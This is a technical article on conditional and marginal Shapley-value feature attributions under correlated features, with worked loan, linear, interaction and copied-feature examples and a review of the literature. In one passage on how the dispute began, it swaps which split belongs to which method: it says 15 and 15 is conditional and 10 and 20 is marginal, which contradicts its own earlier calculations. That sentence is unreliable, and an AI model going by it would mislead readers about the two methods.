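# True to the model or true to the data: conditional and marginal Shapley values when features are correlated

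## Shapley values and the problem of leaving a feature out

A Shapley-value explanation divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's input features. Each feature gets a number, its attribution, and the attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. Lloyd Shapley published the rule for dividing in 1953. It comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how partners might share what they earn together. People now use the rule to explain credit scores, medical risk scores and many other predictions, and the best-known software for this is SHAP.

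Applying the rule to a model requires estimating what the model would output if some of its features were unknown. There are two main ways to do this. One replaces the unknown features with values drawn from the whole dataset, and the other uses only values from cases that match the known features. When features are correlated, the two methods give different attributions for the same prediction of the same model, and researchers have disagreed since 2019 about which is right.

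### One prediction and two features

In a simple example, a lender's model uses two yes-or-no features to predict the chance, in percent, that a borrower will default: whether the borrower paid a bill late in the past year, and whether the borrower has a debt in collections, meaning one handed to a debt collector. The prediction starts at 10. A late payment adds 20, a debt in collections adds 10, and having both adds a further 20. Six past borrowers serve as the background data, the sample of real cases used to fill in unknown features.

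| Borrower | Late payment | Debt in collections | Prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 60 |
| B | yes | yes | 60 |
| C | yes | no | 30 |
| D | no | no | 10 |
| E | no | no | 10 |
| F | no | no | 10 |

A new applicant has both a late payment and a debt in collections, so the model predicts 60. This applicant is the explained input. The average prediction over the six borrowers is 30, which leaves 30 points to divide between the two features.

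Shapley's procedure is to let the features become known one at a time, to note how much the output changes at each step, and to average those changes over every possible order. A coalition is a set S of features treated as known. A value function v assigns each coalition a number v(S), which stands for the model's output when only the features in S are known. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the added contribution of feature i to the coalition S. With n features there are n! orders, and the attribution of feature i is

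φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R) ],

where the sum runs over all orders R, and S_R is the set of features that come before i in the order R. Many orders put the same set S ahead of i: its members can line up in |S|! ways, and the features after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. Grouping those orders together gives the form that most papers print, a sum over coalitions that do not contain i:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

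*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) writes out the case of three features. The weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other feature, and 1/3 for the coalition of both others.

Calculating Shapley values for the loan applicant's two features takes only two orders and four values of v. Two of the values are beyond dispute: v is the average prediction, 30, when neither feature is known, and the actual prediction, 60, when both are. Suppose for the moment that v is 40 when only the late payment or only the debt in collections is known. Whichever feature comes first then adds 10, and the other adds 20. Each feature's average contribution is therefore 15, and the two attributions sum to 30, the difference between the actual and average predictions.

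### What the axioms settle

Much of the appeal of Shapley's rule comes from a uniqueness theorem, which shows that it is the only rule for turning a game v into one number per player that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the numbers to add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one. Symmetry gives equal shares to two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. The dummy axiom gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. Linearity requires that each player's share in the sum of two games equal the sum of that player's shares in each game, and that multiplying a game by a constant multiply the shares by the same constant.

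Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch the short proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods. It starts with a game whose value is 1 if every member of some group T is present, and 0 otherwise. Under the dummy axiom, players outside T get nothing. By symmetry and efficiency, the members of T must split the 1 equally. Any game in which the empty coalition has value 0 is a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity determines its shares too.

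All four axioms are about v, and none mentions the model f. A game takes a set of players and returns a number, whereas a model takes a full row of feature values. As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, machine-learning models "are not coalitional games by default", so someone has to build a game from the model before the theorem applies. Two people who build different games from the same model will both get attributions that satisfy every axiom, each for its own v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, concluded that the uniqueness result is therefore meaningless as a reason to trust any one version. Their conclusion is fair if the theorem was supposed to single out a method for explaining models, but the theorem still holds for games. One can also restate the axioms as requirements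 on f, such as the model dummy axiom, which requires that a feature the model's function does not depend on get zero attribution. Some value functions satisfy these restated axioms and others do not.

### Two ways to fill the gap

Most models need a value for every input, so the output of f when only the features in S are known is undefined until we choose how to handle the missing features. *Explaining by Removing*, a 2020 paper that placed 26 explanation methods in one framework, gives two conditions for a sound definition of this output: it may depend only on the known features, and it must agree with f when all features are known. Some of the methods it covers set missing inputs to zero. Another, from 2009, trained a separate model for each coalition, which requires 2 to the power n models for n features, and the outputs come from models other than f. Conditional and marginal Shapley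 values both keep f as it is and average its output over possible values of the unknown features.

Marginal Shapley values use

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Here x_S holds the known features at their values in the explained input, and X_rest is a random draw of the unknown features from their joint distribution, regardless of x_S. With background data, we replace the known features in every row with the applicant's values, run the model on each altered row, and average the predictions. When only the late payment is known, all six rows get a late payment. Two of them have a debt in collections and four do not, so v = (2 × 60 + 4 × 30)/6 = 40. When only the debt is known, all six rows get a debt in collections. Three of them have a late payment and three do not, so v = (3 × 60 + 3 × 20)/6 = 40. These are the two 40s used above. The 20 in the last sum is the model's prediction for a borrower with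 a debt in collections and no late payment, a combination absent from the table.

Conditional Shapley values use

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

the average prediction among cases whose known features equal the applicant's. The recipe, which Sundararajan and Najmi spell out for training data, is to delete the rows that do not match and to leave the remaining ones unaltered. Borrowers A, B and C paid late, so v = (60 + 60 + 30)/3 = 50 when only the late payment is known. Only A and B have a debt in collections, so v = 60 when only the debt is known. Aas and colleagues justify this choice on statistical grounds: under the usual squared-error measure, the conditional expectation is the best available guess at f(x) from the known features alone.

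With these values, the late payment adds 20 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 10. The debt in collections adds 30 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, which averages to 20. So the conditional method splits the 30 points into 10 and 20, while the marginal method splits them into 15 and 15. Both calculations are exact for these six rows, so the difference isn't due to estimation error. The totals always match because the two value functions agree on the empty and full coalitions and can differ only on those in between.

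The two expectations are equal when the features are independent. We can rearrange the six borrowers so that one has both features, two have only a late payment, one has only a debt in collections, and two have neither. Half of them still paid late and a third still have a debt in collections, but a late payment now carries no information about debts, because a third of late payers have such a debt and so do a third of the others. Matching on the late payment gives (60 + 30 + 30)/3 = 40, and matching on the debt gives (60 + 20)/2 = 40, the same as overwriting. In general, if the known features carry no information about the unknown ones, conditioning on them leaves the distribution of X_rest unchanged, and the two expectations coincide for every coalition and every model. The dispute therefore concerns only dependent features, but this hardly narrows it, because fully independent features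 are very rare in observational data, as Aas and colleagues point out.

### Three close relatives of the marginal method

The marginal method breaks the link between the known and unknown features but keeps the links among the unknown features, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) stress in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. It takes all the unknown values together from a single row of the data. Quantitative Input Influence, a method from 2016, instead uses the product of single-feature distributions. It draws each unknown feature from a separate row, which destroys all the dependence in the data.

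Sundararajan and Najmi give a small example of the difference. Let f = x1 × x2, where both features are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. Under the real distribution, the average prediction is 0.5. The product distribution gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, and f equals 1 for only one of them, so the average is 0.25. The prediction for the input (1, 1) is 1, so its attributions sum to 0.5 under the real distribution and 0.75 under the product distribution. The marginal and conditional methods both give each feature 0.25, while the product method gives each 0.375. "Assuming independence" can thus mean two things, and the marginal method makes only the weaker assumption, that the known features are independent of the unknown ones.

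A third option, uniform sampling, weights all possible values equally, regardless of the data. A fourth replaces every unknown feature with its value in a fixed baseline case, such as a borrower with no late payments and no debt in collections. The five choices give the following results for the loan applicant.

| Source of the unknown values | v(neither known) | v(late known) | v(debt known) | Late payment | Debt in collections |
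|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 30 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Marginal | 30 | 40 | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| Product of single-feature distributions | 26.7 | 40 | 40 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Uniform | 30 | 45 | 40 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Fixed baseline (neither) | 10 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

Marginal Shapley values are the average of the fixed-baseline values calculated using each background row in turn as the baseline, so a marginal attribution summarizes many comparisons with particular people. When the baseline is A or B, who match the applicant, both features get 0 points. With C, the debt gets all 30 points. With D, E or F, the late payment gets 30 and the debt 20. Averaged over all six people, each feature gets 15 points.

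*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) makes a similar comparison using a moving company whose model recommends hiring only men who are good lifters. In the data, half the applicants are men who lift well, 40 percent are men who do not, and the rest are neither men nor good lifters. For a man who lifts well, the recommendation score is 1. The attribution to being male is 0.028 with conditional values, 0.05 with marginal values, 0.075 with the product of the marginal distributions and 0.375 with uniform sampling. A reader checking the model for sex discrimination would form very different impressions depending on the method, though the model requires both features equally.

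### Names for the same thing

The literature has no standard names for these values. Marginal Shapley values are also called "interventional", because overwriting an input resembles a causal intervention, and "off-manifold", because the altered rows may fall outside the data support (the combinations of feature values that can occur). Sundararajan and Najmi call them "random baseline" values. Conditional Shapley values are also called "observational", "on-manifold" and "conditional expectations Shapley". *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls both value functions conditional expectations, one interventional and the other observational. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses that pair of terms.

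The term "marginal" can be confusing because game theorists call the contribution a player adds a "marginal contribution", and both conditional and marginal Shapley values are averages of such contributions. Chen, Covert and colleagues still prefer "marginal" to "interventional", because "interventional" suggests a change to someone's actual debts or blood pressure, when only the number given to the model changes.

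### How the dispute began

The confusion goes back to the paper that made the method popular, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP and brought six earlier methods under one scheme. It defined v(S) as the conditional expectation. A 2016 forerunner, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, had already treated the model's output as a conditional expectation and named the results "expectation Shapley values". To compute v(S), Lundberg and Lee replaced the conditional expectation with the marginal one, under the note "assume feature independence". As a further shortcut, they offered a single run of the model with the unknown features set to their means, which is exact if the model is also linear. Kernel SHAP, their estimation method for models of any type, used the marginal expectation.

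Lundberg and Lee thus defined SHAP values with the conditional value function, but Kernel SHAP approximated the marginal one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) later documented this mismatch by comparing, for each method, the value function its designers proposed with the one its algorithm approximates. Recent papers still differ on which version they attribute to Lundberg and Lee. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) credits them with the marginal version, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) credits them with the conditional one and describes it as standard.

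Taken literally, the 2017 definition makes the marginal calculation an approximation, and a poor one when features are dependent. Aas and colleagues at the Norwegian Computing Center took this view in 2019. They warned that Kernel SHAP's explanations might be very wrong under strong dependence, even for a simple linear model, and extended the method by estimating the conditional distributions. In their experiments, they scored each method by its distance from the "true" Shapley values, by which they meant the conditional ones.

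Later that year, Janzing and colleagues at Amazon replied that no improvement was needed. They argued that an explanation should report what happens to the output when someone sets the algorithm's inputs, which is what the marginal expectation measures. In their view, Lundberg and Lee had therefore computed the right quantity but given the wrong justification. They cited the Norwegian work as an example of the kind of improvement they hoped to prevent.

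More data could not settle this disagreement. In the loan example, both sides can compute their values exactly and would still disagree about which are wrong. The correct values are 15 and 15 if the target is the conditional value, and 10 and 20 if it is the marginal value. In 2020, Chen, Janizek and colleagues proposed that neither target is right in general. They called marginal attributions "true to the model" because these follow what the model computes, and conditional attributions "true to the data" because these follow the correlations among the features.

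## How the two methods divide credit between correlated features

The loan example produced two different splits of the same 30 points, but six borrowers cannot show how the gap depends on the strength of the correlation. A linear model with two features can, because both kinds of attribution then reduce to short formulas. Let the model be

f = b1 x1 + b2 x2,

where b1 and b2 are fixed coefficients. Suppose that the features jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is r. The derivation needs only one fact about this distribution: among cases with a given x1, the average value of feature 2 is r times x1. If r is 0.8, cases that are 1 above average on feature 1 are, on average, 0.8 above average on feature 2.

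### The formula for two features

Each method again needs four values of v.

| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | b1 x1 | b1 x1 + r b2 x1 |
| Feature 2 | b2 x2 | b2 x2 + r b1 x2 |
| Both | b1 x1 + b2 x2 | b1 x1 + b2 x2 |

Under the marginal method, the unknown feature contributes its overall mean, which is zero. Feature 1 then adds b1 x1 whether it comes first or second, so its attribution is b1 x1 regardless of the correlation.

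Under the conditional method, feature 1 adds b1 x1 + r b2 x1 if it comes first. If it comes second, it adds the difference between the last two rows, b1 x1 − r b1 x2. The average of the two is

φ(1) = b1 x1 + (r/2)(b2 x1 − b1 x2),

and φ(2) is the same with the labels swapped. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives this formula and calls the second term difficult to interpret. One way to understand it is as an exchange between the features. Someone who knows only x2 would already expect r b1 x2 from feature 1's part of the model. Feature 2 comes first in half of the orders, so half of that amount moves from feature 1 to feature 2. By the same reasoning, (r/2) b2 x1 moves the other way. The two transfers cancel when b1 x2 equals b2 x1, for instance when the coefficients are equal and so are the feature values. The two methods can therefore agree on a particular prediction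 even when the correlation is strong.

### When the model uses only one of the features

The exchange is easiest to see when credit moves in only one direction. Let r = 0.8, b1 = 2 and b2 = 0, so the model ignores feature 2. For all three inputs below, the prediction is 2 and the marginal Shapley values are 2 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2.

| Explained input (x1, x2) | Expected output if only x2 is known | Conditional value of feature 1 | Conditional value of feature 2 |
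|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| (1, −1) | −1.6 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| (1, 2.5) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

At (1, 1), feature 2 adds 1.6 if it comes first, because cases with x2 = 1 have above-average outputs. It adds nothing if it comes second, because the output depends only on x1. Its Shapley value is the average of these two amounts, 0.8, and the remaining 1.2 goes to feature 1.

At (1, −1), learning x2 first lowers the expected output to −1.6, and learning x1 then raises it by 3.6, to 2. In the other order, feature 1 adds 2, so its average contribution is 2.8, which is more than its whole effect on the model. Feature 1 gets credit both for its own effect and for reversing the misleading drop in the expected output, and feature 2 gets a negative share for causing that drop.

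In the last row, the conditional values reverse the marginal result. The expected output is 4 when x2 is 2.5. Learning x1 lowers the expected output by 2 if x2 is already known and raises it by 2 if x1 comes first. These changes average to zero, so x2 gets all the credit even though the model uses only x1. Such inputs aren't equally likely. Among cases with x2 = 2.5, about one in twenty has an x1 of 1 or less, whereas among cases with x2 = −1, fewer than two in a thousand have an x1 of 1 or more.

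The rule behind these numbers also holds for nonlinear models and non-Gaussian features. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, proved that if a model uses only one of two features, the conditional Shapley value of the other is half the amount by which knowing that other feature shifts the expected output. They also showed that this value can change sign when the data change, even if the model stays the same. If r is −0.8 in the example above, the conditional values at (1, 1) become 2.8 and −0.8. Researchers disagree about whether credit for an ignored feature is an error or useful information.

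### Copies of a feature

As r approaches 1, the two features become copies of each other, and inputs with different values of x1 and x2 stop occurring. If both features have the value x, the conditional formula gives each of them (b1 + b2)x/2, however unequal the coefficients are. At (1, 1), each feature therefore gets a conditional value of 1 in the model with coefficients 2 and 0, and also in models with coefficients 1 and 1 or 5 and −3. All three models make the same prediction for every input that can occur. Their marginal values at (1, 1) equal their coefficients, so the marginal values depend on how training happened to divide the weight between two interchangeable columns.

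With k copies of a feature, whichever copy comes first in an order adds the whole effect, and the others add nothing. Each copy comes first in 1/k of the orders, so each gets 1/k of the credit. An effect of 2 is split into 1 each for two copies, or 0.2 each for ten, even if the model uses only one of the ten. Mohseni and colleagues proved this for any set of columns that encode the same quantity one-to-one, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

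Conditional values thus depend on which features someone lists, and adding a copy of one feature can change the values of others. Kumar and colleagues worked this out for a model with features A and B and an added copy of B. In the loan example, the conditional values were 10 for the late payment and 20 for the debt in collections. Suppose the lender's table has a second column that records the same debts and that the model ignores. The late payment then adds 20 only if it comes before both debt columns, which happens in a third of the orders instead of half. Its conditional value falls from 10 to 6.7, and the debt columns get 11.7 each. The marginal values stay at 15 for the late payment and 15 for the original debt column, and the copy gets 0.

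Chen, Janizek and colleagues saw a similar effect in US health survey data on 25,535 people. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index to the features to be explained, it received credit under the conditional method even though the model did not use it, and the other features became relatively less important.

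One response is to cluster the dependent features and report the sum of the attributions within each cluster. Aas and colleagues proposed this method and used it to reduce 28 variables in a mortgage-default model to 12 groups. Summing removes the arbitrary split between the two debt columns, but their total is 23.3, compared with 20 for the original single column. To get 20 again, the calculation would have to treat both columns as one player.

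Mohseni and colleagues also tested the effect of copies on models that detect malware in Windows program files. When they paired 20 features with exact copies, the total attribution of the originals in one tree-based model, LightGBM, fell from 4.08 to 2.06, very close to the predicted half. With up to 100 copies per group of features, the loss mostly stayed between 40 and 50 percent, so the total did not shrink towards zero. In a second tree-based model, XGBoost, the loss averaged 38 percent but varied widely, and some original features briefly gained credit. The experiment is less strict than the proof because it did not use exact conditional values. The researchers attribute the plateau in LightGBM to its trees splitting on only a small number of the copies. But a model uses any copy that its trees split on, so part of the shift in credit may come from the models and not from the explanation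 method.

### More than two features

To build intuition about correlation, Chen, Janizek and colleagues explained the model f = x1 + 2 x2 + 3 x3 at the input (1, 1, 1), again with means of 0 and variances of 1. The marginal values are 1, 2 and 3 at any correlation. If only features 2 and 3 are correlated, with correlation r, the conditional value of feature 1 is still 1, and the two-feature formula gives 2 + r/2 for feature 2 and 3 − r/2 for feature 3.

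| Correlation | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 between features 2 and 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 between every pair | 1.84 | 2 | 2.16 |

In the last row, feature 2 gains as much from feature 3 as it loses to feature 1. Chen, Janizek and colleagues describe this pattern as correlation splitting the coefficients between correlated features. That description fits the input (1, 1, 1), where all the feature values are equal, but not every input. At the earlier input (1, −1), correlation moved the two attributions further apart, from 2 and 0 to 2.8 and −0.8.

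A general formula covers any linear model f(x) = b0 + bᵀx whose n features are jointly Gaussian. Let μ be the vector of feature means and C the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. The first step is to fill in the whole row of features from the known ones:

m(S) = μ + C[all, S] C[S, S]⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S).

Here C[S, S] is the part of C for the known features, and C[all, S] holds their columns. The result m(S) contains the actual values of the known features and the conditional means of the rest. The second step is to run the model once on that row, so v(S) = f(m(S)). Aas and colleagues showed that a single run is enough because the average output of a linear model equals its output at the average input. The third step is to take Shapley's weighted sum over coalitions.

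Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, proved that the three steps combine into

φ(i) = bᵀ M(i) (x − μ), with M(i) = Σ w(S) [A(S ∪ {i}) − A(S)].

The sum runs over coalitions S without feature i, and w(S) is the usual Shapley weight. The n-by-n matrix A(S) has C[all, S] C[S, S]⁻¹ in the columns of the features in S and zeros elsewhere. For two features with unit variances, M(1) has the rows (1, −r/2) and (r/2, 0), and multiplying out recovers the two-feature formula. The corresponding marginal value is b_i(x_i − μ_i).

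A feature's conditional value can therefore depend on the values of all the other features, while its marginal value in a linear model depends only on its own value. The matrix M(i) does not depend on the coefficients or the explained input, so one can calculate it once and reuse it, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues did in 2020. With many features, even one calculation takes a lot of computation because there are so many coalitions. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) applies an equivalent formula to nonlinear models by approximating each model with a linear one near the explained input. If the features are not Gaussian, the second and third steps still hold for a linear model, but the conditional means in the first step may follow a curve instead of a straight line.

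### When the features interact

In the model f = x1 × x2, which uses both features in the same way, the marginal values depend on the correlation, unlike in the earlier examples. The two methods now disagree about how to share an interaction rather than separate effects. For r = 0.8 and the input (2, 1), the prediction is 2. The average prediction is 0.8, because the average product of two standardized features is their correlation, so each method has 1.2 to divide between the features.

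| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Feature 1 (x1 = 2) | 0 | 3.2 |
| Feature 2 (x2 = 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Under the marginal method, the unknown feature averages zero, so the product does too. Each feature lowers the expected output by 0.8 if it is added first and raises it by 2 if it is added second, so each gets the average, 0.6.

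The conditional Shapley values are 1.8 for x1 and −0.6 for x2. Knowing that x1 is 2, we expect x2 to be 1.6 and the product to be 3.2. The actual x2 is 1, so learning it lowers the expected product by 1.2, to 2. Learning x2 first changes nothing, because the average product among cases with x2 = 1 is 0.8, the same as the overall average. The value for x2 is the average of these two changes, −1.2 and 0.

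For any input to this model, the marginal value of each feature is (x1 x2 − r)/2. The conditional method adds (r/2)(x1² − x2²) to feature 1 and subtracts the same amount from feature 2. When r is positive, the feature further from its mean gains, because knowing its value raises the expected prediction more. The marginal values also contain r, through the average prediction, so even the marginal method depends on the correlations in the data once features interact.

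### Reading the sign and the size

A nonzero marginal value shows that the model uses the feature, whereas a feature the model ignores can still have a nonzero conditional value. As *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) notes, a zero coefficient in a linear model always gives a zero marginal value, but it guarantees a zero conditional value only if the feature is independent of the others. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of body mass index and weight, which are closely correlated. Marginal values can be used to distinguish a model that uses one from a model that uses the other, while conditional values tend to spread the credit over both. A zero value of either kind does not show that the model ignores the feature. In a linear model, a feature at its average value has a marginal value of zero whatever its coefficient, and at (1, 2.5) the conditional value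 was zero for the only feature the model used.

In a linear model, the sign of a feature's marginal value shows whether the feature's current value raises or lowers the output compared with its average value. For a feature the model ignores, the sign of the conditional value in the two-feature case shows whether cases with this feature value tend to have above-average or below-average outputs. For a feature the model uses, the sign of the conditional value reflects both the feature's own effect and the gap between its value and the value expected from the other features. In the product model, feature 2 had a conditional value of −0.6 at (2, 1), even though a larger x2 would raise the output.

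Sarpong and Commey use the marginal value to answer how the prediction would change if we forced the feature to its baseline value, and the conditional value to answer how the expected prediction changes once we observe the feature. These are useful guides, but an attribution equals the change in question only in special cases, because Shapley's rule averages over all orders of the features. For example, resetting one feature of a linear model to its mean lowers the output by exactly that feature's marginal value. In the product model, however, resetting x1 from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 2, whereas its marginal value is 0.6. Similarly, observing x2 = 1 in the first linear example raised the expected output by 1.6, but its conditional value was 0.8.

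A nonzero value of either kind does not show that a feature is related to the outcome the model predicts. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a model that recovers a signal y, equally likely to be 1 or −1, from two measurements. The first, x1, is the signal plus noise, and the second, x2, is the noise alone. x2 can't predict y on its own, but subtracting it from x1 recovers y perfectly, so the best model is f = x1 − x2. Suppose that y is 1 and the noise is −1, so x1 is 0 and x2 is −1. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the marginal method gives 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, while the conditional method gives 0.5 to each. Wilming and colleagues also derived formulas for a version in which the noise in the two measurements is only partly correlated, and the noise measurement still generally gets a nonzero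 value under both methods.

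## The argument for marginal values: a model's inputs cause its output

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal values on the grounds that a program's inputs cause its output. A lender's model, for example, takes a row of numbers and returns a prediction. Changing one of those numbers can change the prediction, regardless of why borrowers pay late or fall into debt. The researchers therefore argue that an explanation of the model should show how changing the inputs affects the output.

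### Setting an input instead of observing it

The argument starts by distinguishing a person's real attributes, such as whether they paid a bill late, from the values entered into the model, such as a "yes" in the late-payment column. The two normally match, but anyone with access to the model can make them differ by typing "yes" for a borrower who always paid on time. The inputs cause the output regardless of how the attributes affect one another. The output here is the prediction of default, not the default itself.

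The next step uses the do-operator, computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for interventions. E[Y | X1 = x1] is the average of Y among the cases where X1 happens to equal x1. E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] is the average of Y if someone sets X1 to x1 in every case. The two can differ when X1 shares a cause with something else that affects Y. Losing a job, for example, might lead to both late payments and debts. In the loan example, the average prediction was 50 among the late payers, but 40 with the late-payment input set to "yes" for all six borrowers. The 10-point difference arises entirely because two thirds of the late payers have a debt in collections, compared with one third of all borrowers.

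For a model with three inputs, setting the first one gives

E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] = Σ f(x1, x2, x3) p(x2, x3),

where the sum runs over all values of the other two inputs. Replacing p(x2, x3) with p(x2, x3 | x1) would give the observational average instead. Setting X1 thus cuts its link to the other inputs but preserves the link between X2 and X3, which is why the marginal method takes all the unknown values from the same row. The same reasoning for any coalition S gives

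E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

and the right-hand side is the marginal value function.

The derivation is correct, and it has the practical advantage of needing no causal knowledge about borrowers. But it depends on choosing to intervene on the model's inputs rather than on the borrower's real attributes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) does not separate the two. It accounts for how the real attributes affect one another, so setting a late payment might also change the borrower's debts.

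The causal argument also doesn't determine where the unknown values should come from. It rules out choosing them to match the known features, but it allows taking them from either a fixed baseline case or a random row. Janzing and colleagues use the population distribution because they want to explain how a prediction differs from the population average. Someone who wanted to know why one applicant scored worse than another could accept the causal argument and use the other applicant as the baseline.

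### The earlier version from 2016

Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier paper contained all their ideas at least implicitly. That paper, *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016), describes an analyst who wants to know whether a moving company's hiring software uses gender or the ability to lift heavy weights. The software approves 20 percent of women. When the analyst replaces the gender entry in every woman's record with a random value, the number of women approved stays the same. When the analyst randomizes lifting ability instead, 20 percent more women are approved, so the software must be using lifting ability. The difference matters legally because a US employer might be able to defend selection for lifting ability as a business necessity. The analyst could not have settled the question by looking at correlations, since gender,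 lifting ability and hiring decisions are all correlated.

Datta and colleagues showed the same problem in real data. They trained four types of classifier to predict income from US census records and arrests from a survey of young Americans, once with gender as an input and once without. For logistic regression, removing gender hardly changed the correlation between gender and the classifier's output, which went from 0.218 to 0.215 for income and from 0.265 to 0.253 for arrests. An auditor therefore could not have used the correlation to tell whether the classifier used gender. The influence they measured by randomizing gender fell to zero, from 0.036 for income and 0.135 for arrests, as it had to, because a classifier can't respond to an input it doesn't have.

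To explain one person's classification, the 2016 method starts with all of that person's values and randomizes more and more of them. The marginal method starts with random values and sets more and more of them to the person's own. Both give the same Shapley values, because reversing the order in which features are changed produces the same changes in output. The original definition of the 2016 method for sets of inputs draws the replaced features from their joint distribution, so its Shapley values are marginal in the strict sense. Merrick and Taly, and also Sundararajan and Najmi, however, describe it as drawing each replaced feature separately, and many later comparisons treat it that way.

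### Credit for a feature the model ignores

The main example in Janzing and colleagues uses the model f = x1 and two features that are always equal, both 0 in half of the cases and both 1 in the other half. The table gives the four values of v for an explained input with x1 = x2.

| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Feature 1 | x1 | x1 |
| Feature 2 | 1/2 | x1 |
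| Both | x1 | x1 |

Under the conditional method, learning x2 before x1 reveals x1 and moves the expected output from 1/2 to x1. Learning x2 after x1 changes nothing. The attribution of x2 is the average of these two changes, x1/2 − 1/4, which is 0.25 when both features are 1 and −0.25 when both are 0. The attribution of x1 is the same. The marginal method gives x2 zero and x1 the whole difference, x1 − 1/2.

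Janzing and colleagues consider it obvious that x2 is irrelevant. It is irrelevant to the program, but their example is extreme. The models f = x1 and f = x2 return the same output in every case that can occur, so ordinary data can't show which column the program reads. Only a test on altered rows can show this, and here those rows contain combinations of values that never occur.

A feature can be irrelevant because the function does not depend on it, or because it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) proved in *Null importance* that the two definitions pick out the same features if the outcome is an exact function of the features, no feature is determined by the others, and some conditions on smoothness and on the range of the data hold. Copied features determine each other, so the result does not cover them. In the example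 above, x1 adds no information once x2 is known, so it is irrelevant by the second definition, even though it is the only feature the program uses.

The conditional method can credit an unused feature even when it is not an exact copy of a used one. Merrick and Taly give a version of the moving-company example in which the model recommends every man and nobody else. The applicants are the same as before, and 90 percent are men, so the average score is 0.9. A man who lifts well scores 1. Every good lifter in these data is a man, so learning either that an applicant is male or that he lifts well raises the expected score to 1, and the conditional method gives each feature 0.05. The marginal method gives 0.10 to being male and zero to lifting. An auditor who took the conditional values as a description of the model would conclude that it relied equally on sex and lifting ability, when it uses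 only sex.

### Axioms for the model and axioms for the game

Sundararajan and Najmi turned this objection into a formal requirement, the model dummy axiom. They call a feature a dummy if changing its value never changes the output of f, whatever values the other features have, and the axiom requires every dummy to get an attribution of zero. Marginal values satisfy the axiom because overwriting a dummy feature in the background rows leaves every prediction unchanged, so the feature adds nothing to any coalition. Merrick and Taly proved that the axiom holds for any distribution of replacement values, as long as the distribution does not depend on which features are known.

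Sundararajan and Najmi use the model f = y² to show that conditional values violate the axiom. Nearly all cases have x = 1, with y equally likely to be 1 or 2, but a few have x = 5 and y = 5. If those few are rare enough, the average prediction is close to 2.5. The prediction at (5, 5) is 25, which leaves about 22.5 to divide between the two features. Since x is 5 only when y is 5, knowing that either feature is 5 is enough to predict 25. Each feature therefore gets about 11.25, even though the formula does not contain x.

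They also trained a model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. They used lasso regression, a way of fitting linear models that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The resulting model used body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, and ignored the other seven features. The conditional method still gave nonzero attributions to the ignored features. The sizes of these attributions mean little, because hardly any patients match exactly on continuous measurements, and the results changed with how close a match the researchers required. But an exact conditional calculation would also give the ignored features some credit, provided that they carry information about the three in use.

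None of this contradicts Shapley's theorem, because his dummy axiom is about the game v, and in the two-copy example x2 contributes to that game by moving v from 1/2 to x1. Janzing and colleagues resolve the apparent paradox in this way. Sundararajan and Najmi agree that the original axioms still hold for v, but argue that they have no natural meaning for a game built from conditional expectations. This goes too far, because the dummy axiom has a clear meaning in terms of information. In such a game, it gives zero to any feature that never shifts the expected output, whatever else is known. Datta and colleagues themselves explained the axiom to mean that a feature that never offers information about an outcome should have no influence.

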